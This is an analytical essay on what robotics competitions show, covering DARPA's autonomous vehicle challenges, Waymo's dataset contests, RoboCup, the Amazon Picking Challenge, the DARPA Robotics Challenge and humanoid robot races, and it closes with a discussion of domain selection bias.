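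A day or two before the Urban Challenge, DARPA gave every team a file of the whole road network and an aerial photograph that teams could use to improve the file by hand. The file listed the coordinates of lanes, stop signs and parking spaces, so the cars didn't have to discover where the roads went or read stop signs. Each team received its list of checkpoints five minutes before launch. Its car then had to plan its own route and find another when a road was blocked, which the desert races had never required.

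DARPA also put 30 Ford Tauruses with professional drivers on the course, but it left out pedestrians and traffic lights. The robots had to merge, queue and take turns at junctions, but their programmers could assume that anything moving was a vehicle.

*A Perception-Driven Autonomous Urban Vehicle*, by Leonard, How and colleagues, describes how the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) simplified the problem further. Its car, Talos, sorted objects into moving and stationary ones without trying to recognise other vehicles. To avoid false alarms, it generally counted an object as moving only above 3 metres per second, about twice walking speed. Talos would probably have treated a pedestrian crossing the road as a fixed obstacle, and steered around where the person was instead of where they were going. This was a reasonable shortcut because the course had no pedestrians.

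The shortcut did cause trouble with other robots, which often drove more slowly than humans. *The MIT – Cornell Collision and Why it Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues) lists seven collisions or close calls between robots during the race. Talos was in five of them, including both collisions. In each collision, it tried to drive around a slow car it had classed as stationary, and the other car moved into its path.

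Talos still came fourth, because DARPA turned dangerous behaviour into time penalties. If all 11 robots had driven their full 60 miles, there would have been two collisions in 660 miles. There might have been more collisions if DARPA's staff had not followed each robot in a chase car and paused it by radio when a crash looked likely. These precautions were sensible, but they meant that finishing the course did not show that a car could drive safely without them.

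### How spinning lidar and prior maps took hold

The challenges' clearest technical legacy is in lidar, and it began with Velodyne, a loudspeaker company in California. Dave Hall of Velodyne and his brother Bruce entered the 2004 race as Team Digital Auto Drive. Their truck, the one that got stuck on the rock, used stereovision, judging distance by comparing the pictures from two cameras. Bruce Hall said in Geo Week News' *DARPA Urban Challenge* that "we became unhappy with stereovision approaches, and went into LIDAR".

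For the 2005 race, the Halls built a rotating lidar with 64 lasers that could scan in every direction. Most lidars of the time scanned a single flat slice, so Stanley needed five of them pointing forwards. Their truck stopped after 26 miles and came twelfth, but the sensor impressed other teams, and Velodyne started selling it for $75,000.

The sensor suited town driving because it could pick out low obstacles such as kerbs. Junior's software did this by comparing neighbouring beams:

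1. Each laser points down at a fixed angle, so on flat ground it traces a circle around the car as the sensor spins.
2. Suppose the sensor is 2 metres above the road and two beams point down at 5° and 5.4°. On flat ground they land 22.9 and 21.2 metres away, which leaves a gap of 1.7 metres.
3. A kerb 15 centimetres high, 21.5 metres away, blocks the 5° beam. The gap shrinks to about 0.3 metres.
4. The software marks an obstacle wherever the gap is much smaller than it should be.

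The two beams hit points that differ in height by only 12 centimetres, which is hard to distinguish from measurement error at that range. The change in the gap is more than ten times as large. Montemerlo and colleagues knew of no case in which Junior hit an obstacle or ran over a kerb in the race.

Velodyne counted its sensor on 12 of the 35 cars in the qualifying rounds and 7 of the 11 in the final, so 58% of the cars with the sensor qualified, compared with 17% of the others (4 of 23). Five of the six finishers carried one, including Boss and Junior. The sensor may not explain all of this difference, because a team that could spend $75,000 on it could probably also afford more engineers and more testing. Virginia Tech came third using other lidars, so the sensor was not essential.

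DARPA's road file also helped prior maps take hold, because every team already had a map and only needed to line it up with the road. A prior map is a detailed map, made before the drive, that the car compares with what its sensors detect. Junior's satellite positioning was typically accurate to within a metre, but a car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.7-metre lane has less than a metre to spare on each side, so an error of that size could put its wheels over the line. Junior therefore used lasers to find lane markings, which reflect infrared light differently from tarmac, and looked for kerbs, then calculated how far it was to the left or right of its position on the map.

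Google began its self-driving project in 2009 with a Velodyne lidar on the roof of its cars and maps recorded on earlier drives. Other companies and university laboratories did much the same, and KITTI, a widely used driving dataset released in 2012, also came from a car with a Velodyne. As more groups used the sensor, it became more useful to newcomers, who could borrow software and compare results.

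That resembles the increasing returns that can lead to lock-in. But spinning lidar also had merits of its own, including a clear signal over a wide field of view, according to the review *Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (2020). Spinning lidar was still the most popular design for cars in 2020, although the car industry preferred lidars without moving parts.

### Cameras in Europe and at MIT

A decade before the desert race, European researchers' cars had covered much longer distances at much higher speeds. At the German armed forces' university in Munich, Ernst Dickmanns built vehicles that steered mainly by camera. His group took part in PROMETHEUS, a research programme that European carmakers and governments ran from 1987 to 1995. In 1994 two of the programme's cars drove more than 1,000 km in ordinary motorway traffic near Paris, at up to 130 km/h. The following year one of them went from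 Munich to Denmark and back, driving itself for about 95% of the way and reaching 175 km/h.

Dickmanns managed this with the slow computers of the time by analysing only a small part of each picture. The software kept a model of the car's motion and the curve of the road, predicted where the lane markings should appear next, and checked only those places. It then used any difference between the prediction and the picture to correct the model. This worked well on motorways, which have gentle curves and clear markings. A desert track has neither, so the roads chosen by the European and American programmes suited different methods.

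Dickmanns's drive and the desert race also had different standards for success. A safety driver sat in Dickmanns's car and took over about once every 9 km on average, although the longest stretch without help was 158 km. In the desert race, needing help once could end the run. If a car needed help at random once every 9 km on average, its chance of finishing the 212 km course of 2005 unaided would be e^(−212/9), or less than one in ten billion. Real failures cluster in difficult places, so the true chance would be higher, but driving 95% of the distance autonomously is clearly a long way from finishing alone. Stanley, however, never had to deal with other traffic at 130 km/h.

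European researchers continued to prefer long drives with people on board. *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018) describes how VisLab, an Italian laboratory, sent four vans, each with engineers inside, over 13,000 km from Parma to Shanghai in 2010. For most of the way, one van went ahead to assess the road and the others followed.

MIT's team took a different approach in 2007, but DARPA's rules gave it a reason to rely more on the map in the final. Its engineers had noticed that people drive well without satellite positioning, so they designed their car, Talos, to give what it detected priority over the map. They expected a road file with only a few widely spaced points, as in DARPA's original description of the race. Talos completed the qualifying rounds without any extra points. When the team realised that the final would not test the ability to drive with so few points,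 it added about 100 by hand to improve its chances.

Talos's approach caused problems in the final. Its estimate of the lane's position could suddenly jump by more than a metre, and on a steep gravel road it mistook the brow of the hill for a kerb. Its course included that road three times, and each time it waited until a timer allowed it to ignore the supposed kerb. A car that relied more on the map would probably have lost less time there, though it might have done badly in a town with a poor map.

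Talos was also an imperfect test of driving by sight, because it carried 15 radars and 12 simple lidars as well as five cameras. MIT had planned to rely on many cheap sensors, but halfway through the project it found the money for a Velodyne lidar, which became the car's main means of detecting obstacles.

### Did the challenges create the self-driving industry?

The best evidence that the DARPA challenges shaped later work on self-driving vehicles is the careers of the people who took part. *Challenges as catalysts* (Hind, van der Vlist and Kanderske, 2024) recounts how Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's team, went on to lead Google's self-driving car project. The paper on Junior, Stanford's car, also lists Anthony Levandowski, who joined Thrun at Google, Dmitri Dolgov, later co-chief executive of Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, and Jesse Levinson, who co-founded the robotaxi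 company Zoox. Chris Urmson, the technical director of Carnegie Mellon's team, later ran Google's project and then co-founded Aurora, which makes self-driving lorries. Google had sponsored both teams.

DARPA also succeeded in attracting newcomers. Of the 195 teams that applied in 2005, 160 had not entered the year before. One of the four vehicles to finish within the time limit came from an insurance company in Louisiana. The contest was cheap for DARPA, at $7.8 million plus the prize, while the first phase of Martin Marietta's contract in the 1980s had cost over $13 million. DARPA's spending does not include the staff and vehicles that companies such as Volkswagen contributed, or the work of more than 1,000 people on the semi-finalist teams, who gave much of their own time.

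But the winners came from established research institutions. Carnegie Mellon had worked on self-driving vehicles since Strategic Computing, and Stanford had one of the oldest AI laboratories in the world. Carmakers had supported PROMETHEUS long before DARPA offered a prize. Computers, lasers and satellite positioning were also improving for other reasons. Even without the races, somebody would probably have started a self-driving car company by the 2010s, though perhaps later and with different sensors.

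In its 2004 report, DARPA stated that without the challenge there would probably have been little progress unless somebody invested substantial new money. Its evidence was mostly about publicity, such as 450 television news segments and 45 million hits on its websites. Ten years after the first race, DARPA (2014) was more careful and acknowledged that the effects on the technology were not easy to quantify.

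Europe is the closest comparison. It had excellent researchers and large carmakers but no similar prize. Its carmakers mostly developed aids for human drivers, while the best-known robotaxi companies started in the United States. That fits the claim that the challenges mattered, but Europe also lacked a company like Google that was able and willing to fund years of development. A fair conclusion is that the challenges brought together the people who started the American industry and gave them a shared design, but that Google's money did at least as much as the challenges to turn that design into a service.

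The military goal that had justified the challenges fared much worse. In 2015 soldiers still drove almost all of the army's combat vehicles. DARPA's anniversary statement lists work on driverless vehicles for the Marines by the truck maker Oshkosh, which had entered all three races, and by TORC, a company linked to Virginia Tech's team. The statement doesn't mention the one-third goal. By then DARPA was using the same kind of contest for other problems, including robots for disasters.

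### Robotaxis, lidar and cameras in late 2026

Google's project became Waymo, which now runs a large driverless taxi service. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported in September that the service had reached 14 cities. In October it opened to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Later that month, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) described an expansion that would take only a week.

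California's regulator publishes usage figures for Waymo's driverless service. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 51,000 a day. Nearly half of the miles Waymo's cars drove there were without a passenger. This is a problem for Waymo's business and not for its technology, since a car can drive just as well empty as full. DARPA's pass marks rewarded finishing a course and included no comparable measure.

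Waymo still uses lidar and prior maps alongside cameras and radar. Tesla, the best-known company on the other side of the argument, sells cars without lidar on the grounds that people drive by sight. MIT's reasoning about satellite positioning in 2007 was similar. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, using cameras and neural networks, with an employee in the car to supervise.

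Waymo's growth settles part of this dispute by showing that lidar and maps are good enough for a large driverless service. The speed of its expansion also weakens the objection that detailed maps would confine such a service to a few neighbourhoods. But its growth can't show that lidar is necessary. Testing that would require comparing serious crashes per driverless mile for cars with and without lidar, on similar streets and in similar weather, with no employee ready to take over. Cost matters too, since a somewhat less capable car might still win customers if it were much cheaper.

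### Waymo's own challenges

Waymo has also organised contests. In 2019 it released the Waymo Open Dataset, which at first contained 1,000 recordings of 20 seconds each from its cars' lidars and cameras, with millions of labels marking objects. From 2020 it held annual challenges in which researchers competed on these data. In two workshops, Hind and colleagues studied the challenges by working through the data, instructions, leaderboards and winners' technical papers.

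In the first year, the tasks included drawing a three-dimensional box around every object in a scene. In 2021 Waymo added a real-time version, and researchers had to measure the speed of their two-dimensional detectors on a particular graphics chip in Google's cloud. In 2022 it replaced the real-time version with a camera-only one. With each change, Waymo chose a new problem for researchers to work on.

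Waymo ranked the entries mainly by a version of average precision. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the labelled box enough. Precision is the share of a program's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. A program can usually find more objects by accepting weaker evidence, but it then raises more false alarms. Average precision is the program's precision averaged across all levels of recall, and a perfect program scores 1.

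The best score for three-dimensional detection rose from 0.7711 in 2020 to 0.7764 in 2021 and 0.7914 in 2022, when the winner led by just 0.0018. Hind and colleagues call this an extreme form of incrementalism, though they suggest that such small gains could decide whether a car hits a cyclist. The scores can't establish that, because a parked car that poses no danger can affect the average as much as one about to pull out. The recordings also stay the same whatever the program does, whereas braking on a real road changes what happens next.

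The camera contest shows how much a score can depend on the rules. Cameras are worse than lidar at judging distance, so a program might recognise a car correctly but place its box a metre too far away. Under the usual measure, this could count as a complete miss. Waymo introduced a measure that tolerates some error in distance, so the same program could score higher without having improved. The new measure may be fair for comparing cameras with one another, but comparing its scores with the old lidar scores would be misleading.

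Hind and colleagues argue that Waymo's challenges give the company skilled work at little cost and tie researchers to Google's tools. First prizes were $15,000 in the early years, and by 2023 winners received at most $10,000 in Google Cloud credit. The contest documents are good evidence that Waymo controlled the tasks, the measures and some of the hardware.

They are weaker evidence that Waymo steered the field as a whole. Hind and colleagues did not interview the participants, so they could not establish what these researchers would otherwise have worked on. KITTI had been available since 2012, and Ford's self-driving company, Argo AI, had run a rival set of challenges until Ford closed the company. To measure Waymo's influence, one could check whether papers on camera-only detection became more common after the 2022 contest than the existing trend would predict, and whether any increase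 came from teams that had entered.

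## Robotics competitions and what a win shows about other settings

In 1988 the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished an experiment, whose outcome is in doubt, from a display of virtuosity, which its organisers arrange to succeed. One of his cases was a crash staged in 1984, when Britain's electricity board drove a locomotive at 100 mph into a steel flask of the kind that carries spent nuclear fuel, in front of television cameras. The flask stayed sealed, as the board's engineers had expected. The crash looked to the public like a test of whether nuclear transport was safe, but the engineers were displaying what they already believed about one kind of accident.

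In an interview with Physics Today, Collins used the phrase "distance lends enchantment" to explain why outsiders are often more certain than specialists. People far from the work don't see the judgement and adjustment behind a result, so it looks more decisive than it is.

Robotics contests are hard to classify as either experiments or displays. Teams rehearse for months, often on copies of the course, and the organisers choose tasks that they expect somebody to manage. Yet most teams lose, and no team finished DARPA's first desert race. A contest is an experiment on the task it sets, because nobody knows beforehand whether a robot will succeed, even at turning a type of valve its team has practised on. But the contest doesn't test whether the robot could turn an unfamiliar valve in a building full of smoke, and organisers who present a win as evidence of that are using the contest as a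 display.

Evidence about other settings has to come from outside the competition, such as a product that does a similar job, a method that outsiders adopt, or a follow-up test in an unfamiliar place. Press coverage doesn't provide this evidence, and neither does a participant's later career, since a good engineer may later succeed with quite different methods.

### RoboCup and the choice of soccer

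Hiroaki Kitano and other researchers held the first RoboCup, an annual robot soccer tournament, in 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov. They proposed soccer as a standard problem to follow chess because it posed new difficulties. Unlike in chess, everything moves at once, each player sees only part of the pitch, and teammates have to cooperate. Their goal was a team of humanoid robots that could beat the human world champions by 2050.

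This was a pure example of technology pull. Robot footballers have little practical use, but the founders hoped that building them would produce methods useful elsewhere.

A soccer score only compares a team with its opponent, so a team that wins 10–0 may still be poor. The organisers have also made the rules harder as the robots improved, for example by replacing a bright orange ball with an ordinary black-and-white one. This keeps teams from relying on old shortcuts, but it makes goal counts a bad measure of progress from year to year.

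The best-known product linked to RoboCup soccer is the Kiva warehouse robot, which carries shelves of goods to human workers. Raffaello D'Andrea, whose team at Cornell University won several RoboCup titles, co-founded Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012. In D'Andrea's league a central computer could direct all of a team's robots, and Kiva similarly had to coordinate hundreds of them. But Kiva's robots follow markers on a warehouse floor and have no opponents. D'Andrea's career is a certain link between the two, but it is only plausible that Kiva also drew on methods from RoboCup. Establishing that would require tracing particular algorithms or designs from RoboCup to Kiva.

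### How RoboCup Rescue's obstacles became standard tests

The record is clearer for RoboCup's rescue league, in which robots search a mock-up of a collapsed building for simulated victims and map what they find. Adam Jacoff and Satoshi Tadokoro founded the league in 2000, according to the standards body ASTM International. Jacoff worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement laboratory.

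Real rubble makes a poor test because no two piles are alike, so NIST's engineers turned each hazard into an apparatus that others could copy. For example, a stepfield is a grid of wooden posts of different heights, which is awkward to cross in much the same way as rubble. Laboratories in Japan and Germany can build the same stepfield and count how often their robots get across. Jacoff's slides in *RoboCupRescue Robot League* also show random mazes with dead ends and uneven floors, for robots that have to find their own way.

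The contests let NIST test these obstacles every year with many different robots. NIST also took robots to the people who might use them. A timeline from NIST (2016) lists an exercise with emergency workers in the Nevada desert in August 2005 and others at training sites in Texas and Maryland in 2006. In December 2005 an ASTM committee began work on standard test methods for such robots, and it met alongside the Texas exercise. The league, in turn, later began building its arenas from the committee's emerging standards.

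The tests are now quite detailed. *RoboCupRescue Robot League Arena Fabrication Guide* (Jacoff and Virts, 2025) describes a lane for drones in confined spaces. The pilot gets five minutes for each of five flight paths, and can earn 50 points for lining the drone up with targets and 50 for making out details. The pilot faces away from the drone and relies on its instruments, typically in the dark and without satellite positioning.

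Emergency services also use the tests. *Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots*, by Messina, Huang and colleagues, explains how a fire or police department can use them to choose a robot and train its operators. In 2018, Robotics Tomorrow reported the first nationwide adoption, in Canada. The apparatus from that year's contest was going to the country's police college and its association of bomb technicians, and Jacoff expected the tests to set a minimum skill standard for bomb technicians nationwide.

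This is good evidence of transfer, though the test transferred more than any winning robot did. The evidence doesn't show how well the scores predict performance in an emergency. Researchers could find out by comparing technicians' scores with how quickly and safely they later dealt with real devices.

In one prominent case of a robot reaching a real disaster, the Japanese robot Quince entered the damaged reactor buildings at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 to measure radiation where people could not safely stay. Jacoff told ASTM International that Quince would not have existed without the contests and the standards. He co-founded the league and chaired the standards committee, so he is not a neutral judge, but Tadokoro, the other founder, did help develop the robot. Quince climbed stairs and sent back readings until its communication cable failed and left it stranded. Short runs through an arena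 give teams little practice at handling hundreds of metres of cable.

### The Amazon Picking Challenge

Amazon chose its contest because a solution would be valuable in its warehouses. Goods there are stored in tall fabric shelving units called pods, which mobile robots bring to human workers. By 2025 workers were putting items into these pods more than 14 billion times a year, and each item has to come out again when a customer orders it.

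*Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) describes the 2015 contest. Each robot had 20 minutes to pick 12 listed items from a shelf stocked with 25 known products, with no human help. An item earned 10 points if it was alone in its bin and up to 20 if it shared the bin with other items, plus a small bonus if it was hard to pick. A robot lost 3 points for dropping an item, 5 for damaging one and 12 for taking the wrong one. The maximum score was 190.

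The winner, from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten correct items and one wrong one, scoring 148. MIT came second with 88, and the third team scored 35. About half of the 26 teams scored nothing. Altogether the robots picked 36 correct items, and the top two teams picked 17 of them.

Suction worked well. Of the 25 teams that answered a survey afterwards, nine used it in some form, and eight of those scored points, compared with five of the other 16. Fingers have to press on an object from opposite sides, which takes careful alignment, whereas a suction cup needs only a single patch of surface. The Berlin robot used suction alone. It relied on feedback from its sensors instead of motion planning, in which a robot calculates a collision-free path before it moves.

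Correll and colleagues warn that the contest may have favoured these choices. The bins were much emptier than real ones, so a robot could usually pull an item out without disturbing its neighbours. Only two of the 25 products, a wire-mesh pencil holder and a set of foam balls, were hard to pick up by suction. Most teams also chose which items to attempt with their score in mind, whereas a warehouse robot would have to pick every item in an order.

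#### What the next teams copied

The contest's earlier results influenced later entries. Hernandez, Bharatheesha and colleagues (2016) write in *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* that they studied the 2015 results, learned that suction worked best and confirmed it in early tests. They added a pinching mechanism for the few products that suction could not hold, such as a dumbbell.

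Delft won both parts of the 2016 contest, with 214 of 246 points for putting items onto a shelf (stowing) and 105 of 185 for picking them off it. Several of its rivals improved their picking scores, though not their robots' grip, by putting the box for picked items below the shelf and using a board as a ramp, so that anything the robots dropped slid into the box.

The Robot Report gives the winner's speed as around 100 picks an hour, but the team reports that its robot picked nine items in 14 minutes 45 seconds, or about 37 an hour. The Robot Report's figure is closer to the robot's stowing speed of 92 items an hour. In 2017 an Australian team won the overall prize with a robot that moved along three straight rails instead of using a jointed arm. Picking speeds that year reached 272 items an hour, compared with about 400 for a person.

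#### From the contest to the warehouse

Amazon's later robots allow an unusually direct comparison with the contest. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that puts items into fabric pods in a working warehouse. The paper analyses 100,000 attempts, and people checked every outcome.

| | 2015 winner, picking | 2016 winner, stowing | Amazon's robot, stowing |
|---|---|---|---|
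| Products | 25, known in advance | 39, known in advance | More than a million in one warehouse |
| Attempts or target items | 12 | 12 | 100,000 |
| Success | 83% | 92% | 86% |
| Items per hour | 30 | 92 | 224 |

The Delft robot of 2016 had a higher success rate than the one Amazon put to work, but its job was much easier. Its team had trained a neural network on about 20,000 pictures of the 39 products, and it could push each item blindly onto the shelf. Amazon's robot had to fit unfamiliar products into crowded bins, behind elastic bands, without knocking anything out. It was nearly as fast as the people on the same floor, who stowed 243 items an hour, but a person still had to unpack and check the items and feed them to it.

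A 12-item contest also can't measure rare failures. Amazon's robot dropped an item, damaged one or left some other defect in 4.83% of its attempts. A robot with that defect rate would get through 12 items without a defect more than half the time, since 0.9517¹² ≈ 0.55. Amazon's robot damaged goods in only 0.24% of attempts, and at that rate a 12-item run would show no damage about 97% of the time. Yet Hudson and colleagues write that damage must be very rare for the system to make commercial sense.

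Amazon uses suction for some warehouse tasks but not others. Three of its robots, Sparrow, Cardinal and Robin, use suction cups to handle separate products or packages. Its newer Vulcan system, which has a sense of touch, also uses a camera and a suction cup to pick items out of fabric pods, the same job as in the 2015 contest but with much fuller bins. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025), which tested a picking method over two million picks, credits the contest with demonstrating that suction can be very effective in real conditions. But factories already used suction, so Amazon might have chosen it anyway. For stowing items in crowded pods, Amazon's engineers instead built a gripper that holds each item between two small conveyor belts and uses a metal plank to push the other items aside. This partly avoids a weakness of suction, which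 can pull boxes apart and crease books.

So the lesson about suction seems to hold for picking, even from crowded pods, but less well for stowing. Correll and colleagues warned in 2016 that tightly packed bins might need radically different hardware and software, including touch sensors, and Vulcan's use of touch partly supports that warning. A company can also change the setting to suit the method. The newsletter *The Box Does Half the Picking* (atomsfrontier, 2026) describes how Amazon's newer storage system keeps goods in rigid, open-topped boxes, where a camera and a suction cup are enough.

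### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

DARPA announced its Robotics Challenge in 2012, after Fukushima had shown how little robots could do inside a damaged nuclear plant. At the finals in California in June 2015, each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks worth one point each. It had to drive a small vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall with a power tool, carry out a surprise task, cross rubble or debris, and climb stairs.

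Human operators helped the robots throughout, from a garage out of sight of the course. DARPA deliberately made communication difficult, hoping to push teams to make their robots more independent. One channel always worked but carried only 9,600 bits a second, so a 100-kilobyte photograph would take 83 seconds to arrive. A much faster channel kept cutting out while the robot was indoors.

The operators typically marked an object such as the valve in an image, and the robot then worked out its own movements and kept its balance. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues conclude in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* that no robot was fully remote-controlled or fully autonomous. They also think teams used the slow channel to rely on their operators instead of improving what the robots could perceive and decide.

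Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015) reports that three teams scored all eight points. KAIST, a South Korean university, won with the fastest time, 44 minutes. Its robot could walk, but could also kneel and roll on wheels, which made it much harder to topple. Atkeson and colleagues found that robots combining legs and wheels did very well on flat floors with a little light debris. They consider it an open question which combination would suit the rubble of a real collapsed building.

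The scoring also rewarded one good run more than reliability. Each team had one run on each of two days, and its better run decided its place. Atkeson's own team, from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon, scored 14 of 16 points over the two days and came seventh. According to ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*, it was the only team to attempt every task without a fall or a rescue by its human crew. Atkeson and colleagues argue that a robot that people have to rescue is useless in a disaster. By that standard, they write, only their robot and Carnegie Mellon's other entry, CHIMP, would have been useful on both days, which excludes the winner. They have an obvious interest in this standard, but it is sensible for a nuclear accident.

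#### What the teams said went wrong

Atkeson and colleagues collected the teams' own explanations of their failures. The teams attributed the falls to operator error, although many people had assumed that the robots were clumsy or moved too fast. Each of the top six teams made at least one major operator error, which led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. The review found no sign that any robot fell because of its speed, though hurrying caused operators to make mistakes.

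Small differences between the practice course and the real one caused trouble too. KAIST had problems because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Another team's robot misjudged the height of the ground by 4 cm and fell. Three teams had software bugs they had missed despite extensive testing in simulation and on copies of the course. Atkeson's team had seen this in an earlier DARPA programme on walking robots, where behaviours that worked perfectly in the laboratory failed on a supposedly identical course elsewhere. Since a method can fail even on a copy of the course it was developed on, winning a competition is weak evidence that it would work in a real disaster.

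Atkeson and colleagues doubted that formal verification would have helped much. A proof about a robot's software depends on assumptions about friction, worn joints, heat and delays, and in their experience these assumptions leave out much of what goes wrong.

One team's results also offer a little evidence on how well success in simulation carried over to hardware. DARPA held a contest in simulation and a round of trials before the finals. TRACLabs, a company that entered as a software team, came 4th of 22 in the simulation, 6th of 16 in the trials and 9th of 23 in the finals. A single team's record shows little, especially as its rivals changed between rounds. Comparing the results of every team that took part in all three would show how far the early rankings predicted the later ones.

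#### Publicity and later use

The contest became famous for its robots' falls. IEEE Spectrum's video of them drew 1.4 million views in its first month. Atkeson and colleagues complained that the public learned only that robots are slow and fall down. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* criticized the event harshly but still called for another. Atkeson and colleagues agreed that repeating it would bring dramatic improvements, as repeated contests had for self-driving cars.

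DARPA's contest has a weaker record of transfer than the rescue league. Atkeson and colleagues judged that none of the robots could have coped with a site like Fukushima. The teams did learn a good deal, for instance that a robot should grab a handrail as a person would, which none of the robots did on the stairs. But such lessons still have to be turned into methods that work elsewhere. Showing transfer would take a follow-up test, perhaps with the same robots, new operators and a building that no team had seen.

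### The humanoid races and games in China

Humanoid robots have since become much better at staying upright. In April 2025 Beijing held a half-marathon for them alongside one for people. Operators had to guide the robots throughout. According to ABC7 Chicago's *Chinese robots ran against humans in the world's first humanoid half-marathon*, teams could change batteries on the way and swap in another robot for a ten-minute penalty. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours 40 minutes. Fortune's *China's first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025) reports that only four of 21 robots finished in time, while *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) counts six finishers. Both could be right if two finished late.

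More than 100 teams entered the 2026 Beijing Yizhuang humanoid robot half-marathon. Qianlong's *北京亦庄人形机器人半马全球招募正式启动* (2026) reports that about 40% of the robots navigated for themselves. The rest ran by remote control. The organisers ranked both groups together but multiplied the remote-controlled robots' times by 1.2.

The race was decided by a penalty that multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2. CGTN (2026) reports that a remote-controlled robot called Lightning, built by the phone maker Honor, finished in 48 minutes 19 seconds, which the penalty raised to about 57:59. An autonomous robot from the same company took 50:26 and won. Without the penalty, the remote-controlled robot would have won by about two minutes. Both robots ran faster than the human record of 57:20, although the penalised time was slower. A multiplier of 1.02 would have reversed the result, and there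 is no technical reason to prefer 1.2, which reflects how much the organisers valued autonomy.

The winning time fell by more than two-thirds in a year, which is remarkable progress on this task, but roboticists disagree about what follows from it. Alan Fern of Oregon State University had been impressed that any robot finished in 2025, but he told Reuters, as Smithsonian Magazine reports, that the race was "more of a hardware endurance demonstration" than one of AI. Rodney Brooks, discussing the 2026 race with Scientific American, said that if a person runs a half-marathon, we can infer a lot about their balance, eyesight and general fitness, because these abilities go together in people, though they need not in a robot. He would have been amazed by a robot that could run safely in a crowd, which he thought was still far off.

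#### Sprints and obstacles

The World Humanoid Robot Games, also held in Beijing, grew from 280 teams and 26 events in 2025 to 666 teams and 51 events in August 2026 (People's Daily Online, *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on*, 2026). After the first Games, The Diplomat (2025) objected that the robots could run fast but mostly lacked the perception and judgement to be useful.

Robots sprinted even faster in 2026. Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026) reports that Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, 0.72 seconds faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58.

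A comparison between two events at the Games is more informative about perception. A smaller robot, Tien Kung Omni, won its class of the 400 metres in 45.66 seconds. The next day, the same team won the 400-metre obstacle race in 4 minutes 11 seconds, about five and a half times as long (Zhang and Chen, 2026, *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*). Obstacles slow people down too, so the gap doesn't measure perception alone. But the head of the robot's development team said the hardest part of the obstacle race was control based on perceiving the surroundings, and that falls were normal.

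Tien Kung Omni's sprint also shows how an event can shape a design. Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026) explains why the robot ran with its hands in front of its face. Its engineers had planned for it to swing its arms like a human, but doing this quickly overheats the shoulder joints. The robot learned the posture by trial and error in simulation because it could then keep up its speed for the whole distance. The posture is a clever way to run 400 metres, but it doesn't help a robot that has to carry a box.

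Some of the hardware may be useful elsewhere. In a report carried by PBS, an Honor engineer said the company's liquid cooling and sturdier structure might one day suit industrial robots. This is plausible because factory robots also overheat and break. If robots with this cooling system worked longer factory shifts than similar robots without it, that would be evidence of transfer.

### The case for competitions

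Contests have limits, but they are better than ordinary research papers at testing everyone under the same conditions. In 2015 Amazon's organisers prepared five shelf layouts of similar difficulty, and each team drew one at random ten minutes before its run. No team could film twenty attempts and publish the best one, as a laboratory can.

Contests also test whole systems. Several teams in Amazon's first contest had impressive parts that failed in combination. One robot had done well in practice, but the layout it was given in the contest required an unusual turn of the wrist, which wound its vacuum hose around its arm. Another team had to tape an umbrella to its robot because the lights in the hall interfered with its cameras. A paper about a gripper or a vision program would probably not have mentioned either problem.

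Finally, competition failures happen in public, whereas a company that tests a robot privately can keep quiet about a fall. Robots in DARPA's contest fell in front of an audience, and many of the teams then volunteered explanations that other researchers could learn from. Researchers learned the lesson about operator error from these failures, and it would have been hard to learn from the winner's score.

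The drawback is that a contest can absorb a lot of effort. The teams surveyed at Amazon's 2015 contest had 157 members in total, half of them graduate students. Correll and colleagues report that some researchers objected to the contest because a rich company was steering publicly funded laboratories towards its own problems while contributing little itself. However, Amazon required every team to release its software and designs, so other laboratories could build on them. Correll and colleagues suspect that this rule kept commercial teams away, so the contest may not have included the best warehouse robots of the time.

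## Domain selection bias and how to calculate it

Domain selection bias takes its name, by analogy, from site selection bias, a problem in evaluating social programmes. Suppose a government tries a job-training scheme in ten volunteer towns before deciding whether to extend it nationwide. If those towns have unusually good trainers, the trial will overstate what the scheme would achieve elsewhere, even if researchers measure its effect in the ten towns perfectly.

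The economist Hunt Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, writes that site selection bias can occur when the chance that a site adopts or evaluates a programme is correlated with the programme's effect there. In AI research, the sites are domains and the effect is a method's success rate, so domain selection bias is the error that arises when the chance that researchers choose a domain is correlated with how well their method does there. The error concerns the target domains, which are all the domains they want to draw a conclusion about.

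Allcott gives two conditions for applying the results of a sound experiment to people outside it. Let D be 1 for a household in the experiment and 0 for one outside it. Y(1) and Y(0) are the household's outcomes with and without the programme, and X is what researchers know about it, such as its income.

- **External unconfoundedness:** D ⊥ (Y(1) − Y(0)) | X. Among households with the same X, being in the experiment is unrelated to the size of the programme's effect.
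- **External overlap:** 0 < Pr(D = 1 | X = x) < 1. Every kind of household has some chance of being in the experiment and some chance of being outside it.

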